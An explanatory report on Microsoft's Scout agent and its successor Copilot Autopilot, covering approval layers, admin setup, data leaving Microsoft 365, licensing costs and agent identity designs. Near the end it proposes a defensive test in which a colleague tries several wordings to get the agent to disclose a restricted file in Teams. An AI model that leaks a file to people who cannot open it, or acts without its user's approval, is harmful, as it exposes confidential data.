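# Microsoft Scout: what the agent may do on its own in Microsoft 365, and who controls it

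## What Scout is and how its limits are layered

Microsoft Scout is an AI agent for Microsoft 365, the subscription suite that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other programs, for instance by reading a calendar and then sending an invitation. Scout is always on, meaning it can start work without a new request from its user. Microsoft announced it on 2 June 2026 at Build, its developer conference, and released an experimental desktop app for Windows and macOS (the Scout preview) the same day. In September, Microsoft announced Autopilot, a personal agent that runs in the cloud as part of its Copilot app (Copilot Autopilot). According to press reports, Autopilot is Scout under a new name. Microsoft began rolling out Autopilot to some customers in November.

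### The June announcement

In its launch post, Microsoft presented Scout as the first of a new category called "Autopilots", which are agents that stay active in the background, have their own identity and act on a person's behalf. Scout connects to Teams, Outlook, OneDrive (where employees keep their own files) and SharePoint (where teams share files), and can draw on chats, email, calendar entries and contacts from them. Users talk to it in Teams. The desktop app also connects it to the web browser, to files and programs on the computer, and to servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Work IQ, another Microsoft component, supplies context about how a person works and what they have due.

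At Build, Microsoft said Scout would work on its own in tools such as Outlook and Teams and help with tasks like preparing for meetings, but it did not give the agent's full details, according to Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model*.

Scout is built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Microsoft says it adds controls over identity, credentials and access so that a company can run such an agent across its workforce. It is also contributing code to OpenClaw that will let organisations check whether their own installations meet their security and compliance rules. *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the Microsoft executive Jacob Andreou, who says autonomy and flexibility are the hallmark of a good long-running agent and also make such agents "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

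Besides OpenClaw, the preview uses a software kit from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, according to Microsoft's answers to common questions about Scout. Through this kit, the preview may send work to AI models from outside companies. This is probably why every user of the preview needs a GitHub Copilot licence.

### What an agent does that a chat assistant does not

Microsoft's existing chat assistant, Copilot Chat, drafts, summarises and answers questions. According to Microsoft's published comparison, it cannot open files on the user's computer, run commands there, control a browser or work unattended. The Scout preview can do all four. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Scout picks its tools and works through the steps, showing its progress and pausing for approval before sensitive ones. Microsoft's overview of the app gives the example of a single conversation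 in which Scout edits code, tests it, emails the results and books a follow-up meeting.

Scout is also meant to be visible to colleagues, unlike a chatbot, which only its user sees. On the day of the launch, Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Launches AI That Works Like an Executive Assistant* (2026) reported that Microsoft said Scout would appear in internal email and calendar systems like another employee.

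Microsoft's launch post includes scheduling across time zones among Scout's tasks. Suppose a project manager in Dublin needs an hour with colleagues in Seattle and Singapore. A chat assistant returns text, perhaps a table of overlapping working hours and a draft invitation, and the manager then checks the calendars, picks a slot and sends the message. Scout can do those steps too, and can prepare material for the meeting. If a chat assistant gets the time difference wrong, nobody else is affected until the manager acts on the error, whereas Scout can put a meeting in other people's calendars at the wrong time.

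Another of Microsoft's examples is spotting a stalled decision, which requires software to follow a discussion over days and detect that nothing has happened. An assistant that waits for questions is of little help, because a user who knew to ask would usually have noticed the delay already. Scout can flag it because it keeps working in the background. Scout only notifies its own user, so there is little to approve, but it needs standing access to a lot of correspondence. An organisation might reasonably allow either this task or scheduling and refuse the other, since the concern with scheduling is what the agent sends, and the concern here is what it reads.

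### From desktop experiment to cloud agent

Microsoft employees used a desktop version of Scout first. At launch, Microsoft wrote that it had built this version to learn how always-on agents perform in real work, and that the agent was taking on coordination and flagging risks earlier. It published no figures for either effect. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces a notice to administrators in which Microsoft described the June customer preview as the experience its employees had been using. The notice did not set a date for general release. A select group of customers got Scout in a private preview. Others could get it through Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, whose features Microsoft describes as previews that may change.

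The launch post described an agent that spanned cloud, desktop and web and had its own identity. The product customers could install in June was narrower, an app on the user's computer that connected to the user's Microsoft 365 account. Statements about "Scout" from that summer can refer to either, and the difference matters when assessing the controls.

The cloud agent became public on 25 September, when Microsoft announced a new version of its Copilot app. *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026) describes the app as a central interface for chatting with AI, writing code and using Autopilot. Constantin reports that users give their Autopilot a name, a role and a goal. The Autopilot has its own memory and workspace in the cloud and keeps working while the user is away, and people can mention it in Teams and Outlook as they would a colleague.

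Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that Microsoft planned a private preview of Autopilot for the end of September. The rollout to Frontier customers began on 17 November at Microsoft's Ignite conference, as the executive Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*. Other parts of the new app became generally available that day, but Autopilot's latest announced stage was still early access through Frontier in early December 2026.

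The evidence that Copilot Autopilot is Scout renamed comes mainly from journalists. Constantin calls it an agent "previously called Scout" and cites the news site GeekWire for its origin in Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), published on 20 November, describes the product at some length without mentioning Scout. But Microsoft had called Scout its first "Autopilot agent" in June, so the new product carries what was then the name of the category. Copilot Autopilot does seem to continue Scout, but that doesn't mean Scout's controls carried over. An agent on Microsoft's servers needs different controls from a program on an employee's laptop, and Microsoft's detailed documentation of Scout covers the laptop program.

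### The Microsoft 365 terms behind the controls

A tenant is one organisation's separate Microsoft 365 environment, with its own users, data and settings. It contains the organisation's mailboxes, Teams channels and SharePoint files, and the organisation's administrators set its rules. When Microsoft writes that Autopilot runs within the "tenant security boundary", it means that the agent works inside this environment and under those rules. Microsoft explains that an organisation must opt in to Frontier, the early-access programme, before its users see any of the programme's features.

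An Entra identity is an account in Entra, Microsoft's directory service. Employees have these accounts, and software can too. Entra identifies the account at sign-in, and other services then grant it access and record its actions. In the launch post, Microsoft promised every Scout agent its own Entra identity instead of a shared, anonymous service account, so that an organisation could trace work to a known actor.

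Under delegated access, by contrast, software acts with a signed-in user's rights and cannot exceed them. If an employee can open the payroll folder, so can an agent using that employee's delegated access, even if nobody had an agent in mind when sharing the folder. Microsoft describes the Scout preview similarly, saying it reaches only what the user's account may use. That seems hard to reconcile with the launch post's promise of a separate identity.

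Intune is Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's computers, including which programs may run on them and how those programs behave. Because the Scout preview is a program on a laptop, administrators can use Intune to block its installation or limit it to particular users or groups. For Copilot Autopilot, they instead use the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website from which they run the tenant.

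### Four questions that decide an action

Whether Scout carries out an action depends on whether the user is allowed to run the agent, whether the agent can reach the data, whether the action needs approval, and whether the user is present. Different people and settings determine these conditions, and the two versions of the product differ on each one.

| Question | Scout preview (desktop) | Copilot Autopilot (cloud) |
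|---|---|---|
| May this person run the agent? | Administrators decide, through Frontier and Intune | Administrators decide, in the Microsoft 365 admin center |
| Can it reach the data? | Only what the user's account may use, plus the local folders the user opens to it | What the organisation's permissions allow; administrators also choose between cloud-only sessions and sessions on managed computers |
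| Does the action need approval? | Scout pauses before sensitive actions; the user can exempt some kinds | The agent checks with the user at some steps; administrators decide whether actions go through automatically |
| Is the user present? | A stricter set of permissions applies to background work | The agent keeps running in the cloud after the user's computer is off |

In the preview, these limits would apply to the Dublin manager's meeting roughly as follows. According to Microsoft's installation guide, the manager cannot sign in until an administrator has completed the access setup. Scout can then check the manager's calendar, and colleagues' calendars only as far as the manager's own account has access to them. If Scout finds a slot and drafts an email proposing it, an approval prompt shows exactly what Scout is about to do before the email is sent, because Microsoft classes sending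 email as a sensitive action. The manager can approve this one email, deny it, or choose "Always allow", which adds the pattern to a list that Scout can act on in future without asking.

The manager's presence matters because a prompt needs somebody to answer it. The preview can also work unattended, either by repeating a standing instruction at intervals (heartbeat mode) or by running saved tasks. Microsoft applies a more restrictive policy to both than to conversation, so an email that Scout could send with the manager at the keyboard may be blocked when Scout is working unattended.

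An organisation's existing data rules also limit what Scout can do. Many companies use a Microsoft service named Purview to mark files with sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" and attach protections to those labels. Microsoft wrote in June that Scout enforces these policies right before it sends or writes anything. A label's rule might therefore block an email even if the user is allowed to read the document and has approved sending it.

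Permission at one layer doesn't grant permission at the others, so a strict layer can partly make up for a weak one. An employee with wide access to company files who habitually chooses "Always allow" has given up much of the third layer. Protection then comes mostly from the limits on who may run the agent and what it can reach. Administrators control those limits, but the employee develops the habit while answering individual prompts.

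Copilot Autopilot goes further, because it normally works without the user. In one of the demonstrations Microsoft published in November, the agent gathers receipts from the user's inbox, enters them line by line in an expenses web app on a remote computer, and checks with the user before it submits the form. When a user sets up an agent, it likewise proposes a plan and starts once the user approves it. But administrators can also choose whether the agent's actions are approved automatically. If they are, the agent could submit a form that is ready at midnight without waiting until morning for the user's approval, and the user would learn of any mistake afterwards.

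## Deciding whether to switch Scout on, and for whom

Nobody can use Scout at work until an administrator turns it on. The preview is off by default, according to the June notice that itelio reproduces, which recommends that administrators review it with security and compliance staff before enabling it. An administrator must also open Frontier and set up billing before anyone can use Copilot Autopilot. The hard question about the preview is whether to let company data go to AI models outside Microsoft 365. Spending matters more with Autopilot, and Microsoft has published less about where its data goes.

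### Switching on the Scout preview

Microsoft's access guide lists four tasks that administrators must finish before users can sign in: open Frontier to the right people, configure a policy in Intune, sign an attestation and assign GitHub Copilot licences. The work may fall to several people. An AI Admin, Security Admin or Office Apps Admin can set up Frontier, according to Microsoft's guide to the programme. Someone with administrator rights in Intune must configure the policy, and whoever runs the organisation's GitHub account assigns the licences.

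The Frontier setting is in the Microsoft 365 admin center, under Copilot, and can be set to no access, all users or specific users. A change can take about three hours to reach the selected users, who each need a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Anyone not selected cannot sign in to Scout. But the setting applies to Frontier features in general, so an organisation that already chose "All users" to try another feature has to rely on the remaining steps to limit Scout.

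The Intune policy enables sign-in on particular computers. According to Microsoft's setup guide, the administrator downloads template files for Scout, imports them into Intune and creates a policy for Windows, then uploads a separate profile for Macs. On Windows, the administrator sets "Allow Clawpilot Frontier access" to "Enabled" and assigns the policy to all devices or to a pilot group. Clawpilot was Microsoft's internal name for Scout, and some of the templates still use it. If the setting is disabled or not configured, users may see a waitlist screen. Waiting won't get them past it, because an administrator has to change the policy or get it onto the computer.

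Scout needs both Frontier access, which belongs to a person, and the Intune policy, which takes effect on a device. If a pilot member moves to a second laptop without the policy, Scout should be blocked there. A colleague who borrows a pilot laptop still needs Frontier access. A home computer that the organisation doesn't manage can't receive the policy.

The attestation is a form an administrator uses to opt the organisation in and confirm that it accepts how Scout handles data. Microsoft requires it even from organisations that already use Frontier. The form covers the whole organisation, so an administrator can block Scout for everyone by not submitting it, but can't use it to limit Scout to certain employees.

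GitHub Copilot licences come last, and they must be business or enterprise licences. They are separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot licence that Frontier requires. Each user also needs a GitHub account, which Scout uses to bill for tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure usage. This step may exclude very few people at a software company, since many developers will already have a licence, but a sales department probably has none.

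Microsoft places few restrictions on downloading Scout and enforces access at sign-in, so an administrator who finds the app on a laptop can't conclude that its owner can use it. A more common problem will be that an employee installs the app, fails to sign in and gets no clear explanation. The notice to administrators therefore suggests telling the helpdesk that a failed sign-in typically means a missing prerequisite.

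### The data behind the attestation

Microsoft says it requires the attestation because Scout can send data outside Microsoft 365. The app runs on the user's computer, but its language model runs elsewhere. To decide on its next step, Scout has to send the model the user's instruction and whatever material the task needs, such as the text of an email thread.

These requests go through GitHub Copilot, which operates under separate terms, according to Microsoft's answers to questions about responsible use. The prompts, the content and related data may then go on to outside companies that provide the models. Microsoft lists several protections that do not apply to this processing:

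- data residency commitments, which are promises about the country or region where data stays
- retention policies, which set how long an organisation keeps data and when it deletes it
- enforcement of sensitivity labels
- eDiscovery, the tools with which lawyers and investigators search an organisation's records

Suppose an employee asks Scout to summarise a dispute with a supplier. The original emails stay in the mailbox, where the firm's retention rules still cover them and its lawyers can still find them. But the retention rules don't cover the text that Scout put in the request, and the lawyers can't search that copy with eDiscovery. If the firm has promised the supplier to keep the correspondence within the European Union, it can no longer rely on Microsoft's residency commitment to help it keep that promise. A firm with many such contracts might reasonably turn down the preview for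 this reason alone.

Microsoft's wording varies on how often data leaves. The access guide says that Scout "can route" data outside, and the answers on responsible use mention external AI services "in certain cases". But the same answers state without qualification that Scout's exchanges with language models go through GitHub Copilot. An organisation should assume that they always do, which is also consistent with the compulsory GitHub licence.

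Other data stays closer to home:

| Data | Where it is | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing email, chats and files in Microsoft 365 | The tenant | The organisation's usual security and compliance controls |
| Scout's session history and its memory of the user | The user's OneDrive, inside the tenant | Microsoft's data protection agreement and the organisation's OneDrive and Purview settings |
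| Files that Scout creates | A workspace folder on the user's computer | Mainly the organisation's controls on the computer |
| Instructions for automations, and results from servers that use the Model Context Protocol | The user's computer | The organisation's controls on the computer; Microsoft's data protection agreement for Microsoft 365 does not apply |
| Prompts and the content sent with them | Outside Microsoft 365, through GitHub Copilot and possibly an outside model provider | GitHub Copilot's separate terms |

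If a firm connects Scout to its customer database through a Model Context Protocol server, the results end up on the employee's laptop, which is easy to overlook. Disk encryption and remote wiping then matter more than they would for someone who only uses Microsoft 365 in a browser. The session history, by contrast, stays in OneDrive, so the firm may be able to reconstruct much of a conversation from it, even though it can't search the copy that left.

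Microsoft also says that Scout does not use customer data to train AI models. But compliance staff still need to read GitHub Copilot's own terms, including any on how long the model providers keep a request. They should also check the organisation's GitHub settings, since Microsoft refers to providers "configured through GitHub Copilot".

The attestation records that the organisation knew about the arrangement and agreed to it, but it adds no protection. The person who signs it should therefore have the authority to accept the risk for the firm and its clients. The technician who configures Intune often won't have that authority.

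Even a preview limited to a few employees can expose other people's data. A pilot user's mailbox is full of messages from colleagues, customers and suppliers who never agreed to take part, and Scout can include any of those messages in a request. When an organisation chooses its first users, it also chooses which mailboxes and shared folders to expose, so it should consider what each candidate can open as well as who is keen to try the agent.

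### The administrator's settings for Copilot Autopilot

Administrators manage setup, onboarding and pending access requests on the Autopilot page under Copilot in the Microsoft 365 admin center, according to Microsoft's November description. Intune has an older feature also called Autopilot, and Asböck (2026), in *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model*, warns readers not to confuse the two.

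Besides setting access, session location and approval, administrators have to turn on usage-based billing, in which an organisation pays according to how much work the agent does. Autopilot cannot be set up without it.

An administrator should expect access requests from people outside the chosen group. Asböck explains that Microsoft shows advanced features such as Autopilot to all Copilot users, including those whose organisation hasn't enabled them. These users can't use the feature, and it costs nothing until they can. Someone needs to be responsible for pending requests and have a rule for answering them, or a pilot of 20 users could grow to 60 through individual exceptions.

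The choice between cloud-only sessions and sessions on managed computers mainly affects local files. In its October round-up of Copilot features, Microsoft (2026) describes an agent that can work across the user's local files as well as on a remote computer of its own. Cloud-only sessions should keep the agent away from files that exist only on a laptop, but then it can't help with work that depends on them. For an organisation that keeps most of its documents in OneDrive and SharePoint, this limitation matters little, and cloud-only is the safer place to start.

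A firm has good reason to leave automatic approval off during a pilot, because it can learn what the agent gets wrong by looking at which actions users refuse.

Microsoft has not published a complete set of defaults. Access is off in practice, since an organisation must first join Frontier and enable billing. The November description gives no starting value for session location or automatic approval. The October round-up mentions "approval guardrails" that keep consequential actions under human control, which suggests Microsoft expects approval to be normal, but it doesn't give the switch's default position in a new tenant. An administrator should therefore check both values in the admin center before admitting the first user. Checking them again during the pilot is worthwhile because Frontier features can change.

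It is also unclear whether Autopilot's model requests leave Microsoft 365. They probably no longer go through GitHub Copilot, as they did in the preview, because Microsoft charges for Autopilot in its own Copilot Credits and does not list a GitHub licence as a requirement. But Copilot still includes other companies' models. Spataro writes that it combines models from across the industry and that employees can choose ones from OpenAI or Anthropic, within their organisation's policies. For Cowork, the Copilot feature for delegating a single long task, an administrator has to turn Anthropic on in the tenant.

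Microsoft says Autopilot runs within the tenant security boundary and promises that it will respect the organisation's permissions and guardrails, but doesn't specify which company processes a request or in which country. The October round-up promises "supported" information-protection and compliance capabilities without listing them. A firm that rejected the preview because of outside processing should ask Microsoft to state in writing which companies process Autopilot's requests, where they do so, and whether retention, labels and eDiscovery cover the results. Autopilot's usage reports will show which models the agents used most, but only after the data has gone to those models.

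The controls around the agent are also new. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in Microsoft's Ignite announcements, of which only 76 were generally available. Most of the new controls for agents in Entra, Intune, Purview and Agent 365 (Microsoft's service for monitoring and restricting agents) were still in preview, and Office Watch advised administrators to try them in a test tenant. An organisation that adopts Autopilot now is therefore testing both the agent and some of the tools for supervising it.

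### Licences and running costs

Both versions have a fixed and a variable cost. The preview requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and a GitHub Copilot licence for each user, and charges for AI use through GitHub. Autopilot requires the Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and uses Copilot Credits. The blog post *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (rquickenden, 2026) stresses that the usual $30 licence does not include Autopilot.

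Asböck explains that the licence covers everyday requests, while credits pay for heavier work such as agents that run for hours unsupervised. That makes an always-on agent harder to budget for than a chat assistant, which costs more only when people ask it more questions. Autopilot can use credits overnight on a goal that somebody set weeks earlier. In a demonstration at Ignite that rquickenden describes, an Autopilot had prepared 40 draft replies in Teams for its user to review. Preparing such a batch uses credits even if the user discards most of the drafts.

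Some small firms no longer need an administrator to turn on billing. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* that Microsoft would turn on usage-based billing by default for new Copilot Business subscriptions bought through its partners. Each user gets a default limit of 4,000 credits a month, which the customer can adjust. Heil (2026), in *Copilot Spending Policies*, puts 4,000 credits at about $40, so 100 users could spend up to about $4,000 a month under a limit the firm may never have reviewed. These firms must still join Frontier before anyone can use Autopilot, but they can't rely on billing being off to prevent its use.

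Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* describes a cost dashboard in the admin center where administrators can allocate credits and set budgets, alerts that warn of overspending, and hard caps that prevent it. Microsoft wrote this guidance before Autopilot's release, when these controls covered only Cowork and one programming interface, with more services to follow. Administrators should confirm that Autopilot's spending appears in the dashboard and counts towards the cap before relying on either.

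### A pilot with 20 people in a firm of 500

Suppose a firm of 500 wants to try the Scout preview with 20 employees. It should settle the attestation first, even though Microsoft lists it third, because a refusal from the compliance team would make the technical work pointless. The firm should choose the 20 employees in the same discussion. Microsoft says the preview is not for work that needs guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings, medical decisions and financial transactions that bypass approval. Project managers who spend their days arranging meetings and chasing replies are better candidates than the legal or payroll teams, whose mailboxes are also more sensitive. The group should include some Mac users if the firm has them, since Macs need their own profile.

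| Step | The firm's choice | Reason | Sign of a wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Sign after compliance staff have checked client contracts and GitHub's terms | It commits the whole firm | Sign-in fails for everyone, with no clear cause |
| Frontier | "Specific users": the 20, plus the administrator who will manage Scout | "All users" would open early features to all 500 | Other employees report new Copilot features, or the administrator can't find Scout in the admin center's list of agents |
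| Intune | Enable the Frontier access setting and assign it to the pilot computers, for Windows and Mac | It keeps sign-in off the firm's other machines | Pilot users see the waitlist screen, or the policy appears on other people's computers |
| GitHub Copilot | Assign a business or enterprise licence to each of the 20 and check that each has a GitHub account | Scout uses GitHub for its models and billing | Someone with Frontier access and the right policy still can't use Scout |

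The extra person on the Frontier list is the administrator. Microsoft notes that Scout may not appear in the admin center's agent management unless the administrator's own account is enrolled in Frontier.

If a pilot user sees the waitlist screen, Microsoft's guide suggests checking that the setting is enabled, that the policy covers that computer and that the computer has synchronised with Intune since the change. If only Mac users have trouble, the likely cause is their separate profile, which the administrator must upload as a custom profile for the device channel and assign to the right machines. If the administrator changed the Frontier setting that morning, the three-hour delay may be the cause.

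A policy that reaches too many computers is harder to notice, because nothing appears to be broken. Suppose the administrator assigns the Windows policy to all devices by mistake. The pilot still goes smoothly, because the other 480 employees have no Frontier access and can't sign in. Two months later, a colleague sets Frontier to "All users" so that everyone can try an unrelated feature. The attestation is already in place and the policy is on every Windows laptop, so every developer with a GitHub Copilot licence can now use Scout, even though nobody decided to give them access.

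Microsoft's checks at the end of the setup would not catch every case of this. The administrator confirms that the assigned devices are in the target groups and that a user on a managed device can sign in. The firm should also have someone outside the pilot try to sign in on an ordinary company laptop, and confirm that the attempt fails. The attempt can fail even when one of the barriers is missing, as it would have here in the first two months. So the administrator also needs to review the assignment groups for both Windows and Mac, which is the remedy Microsoft gives for a policy that applies to the wrong audience.

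Piloting Copilot Autopilot instead takes fewer technical steps. The firm opens Frontier to the same 20 people, gives only them access to Autopilot, restricts sessions to the cloud and leaves automatic approval off. The signs of a mistake also differ. A growing list of active groups in the usage report suggests that access is too wide. An agent working on files stored only on someone's laptop shows that sessions are not limited to the cloud. If users find that the agent has submitted forms or sent messages they never saw, the administrator should check the approval setting first.

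The firm also has to choose a spending limit. *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) describes Copilot Business as a product for organisations with up to 300 seats, separate from the enterprise licence. A firm that may one day extend Copilot to all 500 employees would probably hold enterprise licences, so the 4,000-credit default may not protect it. It can set the same limit itself. Twenty people with 4,000 credits each could use 80,000 credits a month, or about $800, on top of $600 for their licences at $30 each. At the same limit, credits for all 500 employees could cost up to $20,000 a month, on top of $15,000 for licences. If the pilot's agents stop working before the end of the month, the cap may be too low, or some users may have given their agents goals that are too broad. Checking each person's spending will help the firm tell which.

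The firm will need its own figures to decide whether to go further. Microsoft says it evaluates the preview on task completion, response quality, user feedback, and safety and compliance, but its answers on responsible use include no scores. For a month, the 20 users could record which tasks the agent finished without correction, which actions they refused, and how much time they spent checking its work. It would help to agree on acceptable levels before the pilot starts, so that attachment to the agent doesn't influence them.

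## Whose identity Scout uses and what it can reach

What Scout can read and change depends on whose account it uses. Microsoft has said both that Scout uses the employee's account and that it has its own. The desktop preview almost certainly uses the employee's account. Copilot Autopilot has its own identity, but Microsoft hasn't made clear whether it also uses its user's permissions.

### Two descriptions of one product

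In its launch post, Microsoft promised each agent its own Entra identity, with credentials scoped to the task at hand, and said agents can reach only the resources and destinations the customer has approved. The notice to administrators that itelio reproduces also describes Scout as one of a category of agents "with their own identity". That notice was about the desktop release, so the claim of a separate identity doesn't refer only to the later cloud product.

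Microsoft describes this differently in its answers on responsible use of the preview. There, Scout uses the employee's existing Microsoft 365 credentials and "operates with the same permissions and access controls that apply to your account". On Windows, it signs in through Web Account Manager, the component that handles work accounts. It is hard to see how credentials that carry all of an employee's permissions could also be scoped to a single task.

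The second account is more reliable for the preview because it describes the software that customers install and explains how sign-in works. An email Scout sends for the Dublin manager therefore presumably comes from the manager's own address. A colleague who receives it may be unable to tell that an agent wrote it, which doesn't match the launch-day reports that Scout would appear in email like another employee.

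The evidence for a separate identity is better for Copilot Autopilot. Microsoft wrote in November that each Autopilot runs with "its own identity in Agent 365", and Constantin had reported the same of the cloud agent in September. But an agent can have its own identity and still work with its user's rights, so an administrator can't tell from the identity alone which files Autopilot can open. Heil (2026), in *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport*, distinguishes between an agent identity, an agent acting on behalf of a user and an agent with a user account, and warns that the same governance doesn't apply to all three.

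### How delegated access works

Suppose the Dublin manager asks the Scout preview to find a free hour next week. Microsoft hasn't published each step for Scout, but delegated access in Microsoft 365 normally works like this:

1. The manager signs in to the app. Entra checks the account and applies the organisation's conditions, such as a second proof of identity.
2. Entra issues an access token, a short-lived digital pass. It identifies the manager and the app, and lists the kinds of access the app has, such as reading calendars.
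3. The app attaches the token to its request for the calendar.
4. The calendar service checks the token, the app's permissions and the manager's own rights to that calendar. It then returns the entries or refuses.

Sometimes an agent requests data through another program. Microsoft describes this in notes on extending Copilot with plugins, which are add-ons that connect it to other services. Copilot passes the user's token to the plugin, which validates it and exchanges it for a new token that lets the plugin request data from Microsoft 365 on the user's behalf. Access still depends on the user's rights, however many programs are involved. In the same notes, Microsoft contrasts this with Entrabot, an agent that has its own identity and can act either for itself or for a user.

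What an agent can reach under delegated access is an overlap of three sets:

**Reach = U ∩ A ∩ P**

U is the set of everything the user may do, A is everything the app has permission to do, and P is everything the organisation's policies allow. The symbol ∩ means that an item must be in all three sets. Each item is an operation on a particular file or message, since a user may be able to read a contract but not change it.

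Microsoft describes two of the three sets in its overview of agents for Copilot. Copilot and its agents can access only the data that the user is authorised to access, and they follow the organisation's Conditional Access policies. These are Entra rules that can, for instance, refuse a sign-in from an unmanaged computer. If a policy refused the sign-in, P would be empty and the agent could reach nothing, whatever the user's rights.

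The figures in this example are invented. The manager's firm has 200,000 files in Microsoft 365, and its policies block AI agents from accessing 5,000 of them.

| Set | Files (invented) |
|---|---|
| U: files the manager can open | 12,000 |
| A: files on the sites the app has permission to read | 150,000 |
| P: files the firm's policies let agents use | 195,000 |
| U ∩ A: files that the manager can open and the app may read | 10,000 |
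| U ∩ A ∩ P: files the agent can reach | 9,600 |

The last step removes only 400 files, because the other 4,600 that the policies protect were already out of reach. Working this out requires counting the overlaps between U, A and P as well as knowing their totals. An administrator who knows only that an app may read 150,000 files therefore knows very little about what it can do for a particular person.

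Giving the app permission for all 200,000 files could add at most 2,000 to the agent's reach, since the manager can't open the rest. An administrator should probably assume that the Scout preview already has this broad permission. If Scout has the same permissions as the user's account, the app's permissions exclude almost nothing, and the limits that matter are the manager's own rights and the firm's policies.

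### Local files and websites

The formula covers requests to Microsoft 365, but the Scout preview also works in a browser and in local folders the user gives it access to. According to Microsoft's FAQ, connecting Scout to email, calendar, Teams and OneDrive is an optional step after sign-in. A cautious user could start with a folder of local files, without connecting their mailbox.

Scout's access through the browser is harder to restrict. Microsoft's guide to using Scout includes an example of asking it to look up costs in the Azure portal, the website for managing Microsoft's cloud services. A visitor's permissions on a website depend on the account that has signed in, not on the Scout app's permissions in Entra. If the manager signs in to a payroll site in the browser that Scout controls, Scout can probably use the site too, whatever permissions the firm has set in SharePoint.

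Users can narrow this reach themselves. Scout's settings have a switch for each of four categories of tools: local files, commands on the computer, the browser, and Work IQ, which Scout uses for complicated questions about Microsoft 365 data. When a user turns off a category, Scout can't use those tools. A project manager who wants help with scheduling, for example, has little need for the command line and could turn it off.

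### How a separate identity works

Microsoft was giving agents their own accounts before it announced Scout. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2025) introduced "Agentic Users", which it described as AI-powered colleagues with full organisational identities. Some agents that customers build in Microsoft's Copilot Studio tool can now have a Microsoft 365 account, a directory profile and a place in the organisation chart, according to the company's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026).

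Baeke (2026), in *Autopilots*, explains the design from the builder's side. He made an agent called DocHelper, which reads documents that people send it and summarises them. It is a custom agent of the kind Microsoft calls an autopilot, and Copilot Autopilot may differ in its details. The setup goes roughly as follows:

1. The builder creates a blueprint in Entra for a kind of agent. The blueprint includes the permissions that such an agent asks for, for example to read its mail.
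2. An administrator consents to those permissions. Until then, the agent has none of them.
3. Somebody "hires" an agent. Entra creates an agent identity and a user account to go with it, with a mailbox, a Teams account and a human manager.
4. The new agent inherits the permissions that the administrator approved for the blueprint. It has no password of its own, because the blueprint obtains access tokens for it.

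After that, the agent's reach grows as people send it email, add it to chats and share files with it, much as a new employee's does. The formula is shorter:

**Reach = G ∩ P**

G is everything people and administrators have granted the agent's account, and P is again what the organisation's policies allow. The expression no longer includes the user's own rights.

In the same invented example, suppose the manager's agent has its own account. The agent is a member of a project site with 800 files, the manager shares another 150 with it, and a colleague in finance shares 50 budget files. Policies exclude 20 of the project site's files. The agent can then reach 980 files, about a tenth of the 9,600 it could reach through the manager's account. This is a big improvement for an organisation with poorly managed permissions, because the agent starts with access to almost nothing.

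But the manager may not be allowed to open the 50 budget files. The colleague in finance might have shared them so that the agent could check a deadline, without realising that the manager can now ask the agent what the budget says. Delegated access prevents this because the agent can never open a file that its user can't. If the agent has a separate account, everyone who shares something with it needs to know who else can ask it questions.

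A separate account also makes it easier to stop an agent without locking out the employee. Microsoft (2026) announced at Ignite that agent-specific identities and risk controls would let security teams restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer while the employee keeps their own access. That may eventually change how desktop agents such as the Scout preview work. Microsoft also says that agents with their own user identities are subject to the same kinds of policy as people, including sensitivity labels and information barriers, which stop certain groups inside a company from communicating with each other.

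The drawback of giving an agent its own account is that the firm has another account to manage. When an employee leaves and the firm disables their account, an agent that depends on it also loses access, but an agent with its own account may keep running until somebody remembers it. Customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by November, six months after its launch, so forgotten accounts could become a common problem.

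### Which design Copilot Autopilot follows

Microsoft's demonstrations suggest that Copilot Autopilot combines the two designs. In one demonstration, the agent joins a Teams conversation as a member of the group, as an agent with its own account would. In another, it collects receipts from the user's inbox. According to Microsoft, it maps the user's commitments, collaborators and work patterns during setup. The agent couldn't do either of these last two tasks with only a new account and an empty mailbox, so it must have some access to the user's data. Microsoft says Autopilot respects the permissions the organisation sets, but doesn't say whether those are the user's permissions, the agent's or both.

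If both designs apply, the agent can reach everything in either set. In the invented example, that would be the manager's 9,600 files plus the 50 budget files, since the manager can already open the other 930 files that the agent's account can reach. The organisation would have the first design's wide access and the second design's risk of passing information between people.

This matters more in Teams conversations. Suppose a colleague mentions the manager's agent in a group chat and asks when the supplier contract ends. The manager can open the contract, but the colleague can't. If the agent uses the manager's permissions to answer, it discloses information from a restricted file to everyone in the chat.

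A firm can find out how its own agents behave with two harmless files, each containing an odd phrase that the agent couldn't guess.

| Test | What a correct answer would mean |
|---|---|
| The user asks for the phrase in a file that only the user can open | The agent works with its user's rights |
| The user asks for the phrase in a file that a colleague has shared with the agent but not with the user | The agent has access of its own, and its user can benefit from it |
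| A colleague mentions the agent in Teams and asks for the phrase in the first file | The agent can pass on its user's files to people who can't open them |

The second test is possible only if the agent's account appears when people share files. The third is the one to run before the pilot starts, and if the agent answers correctly, that would be a good reason to keep agents out of group chats. The colleague should try several wordings, because a language model may refuse one and answer another.

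### Are existing permissions a sufficient limit?

Microsoft says Scout is secure, partly because it accesses only what the user's account may use. There is a reasonable case for relying on this. The organisation doesn't have to design new permissions for the agent. Its existing restrictions all still apply, and Scout can't show users files they couldn't already open.

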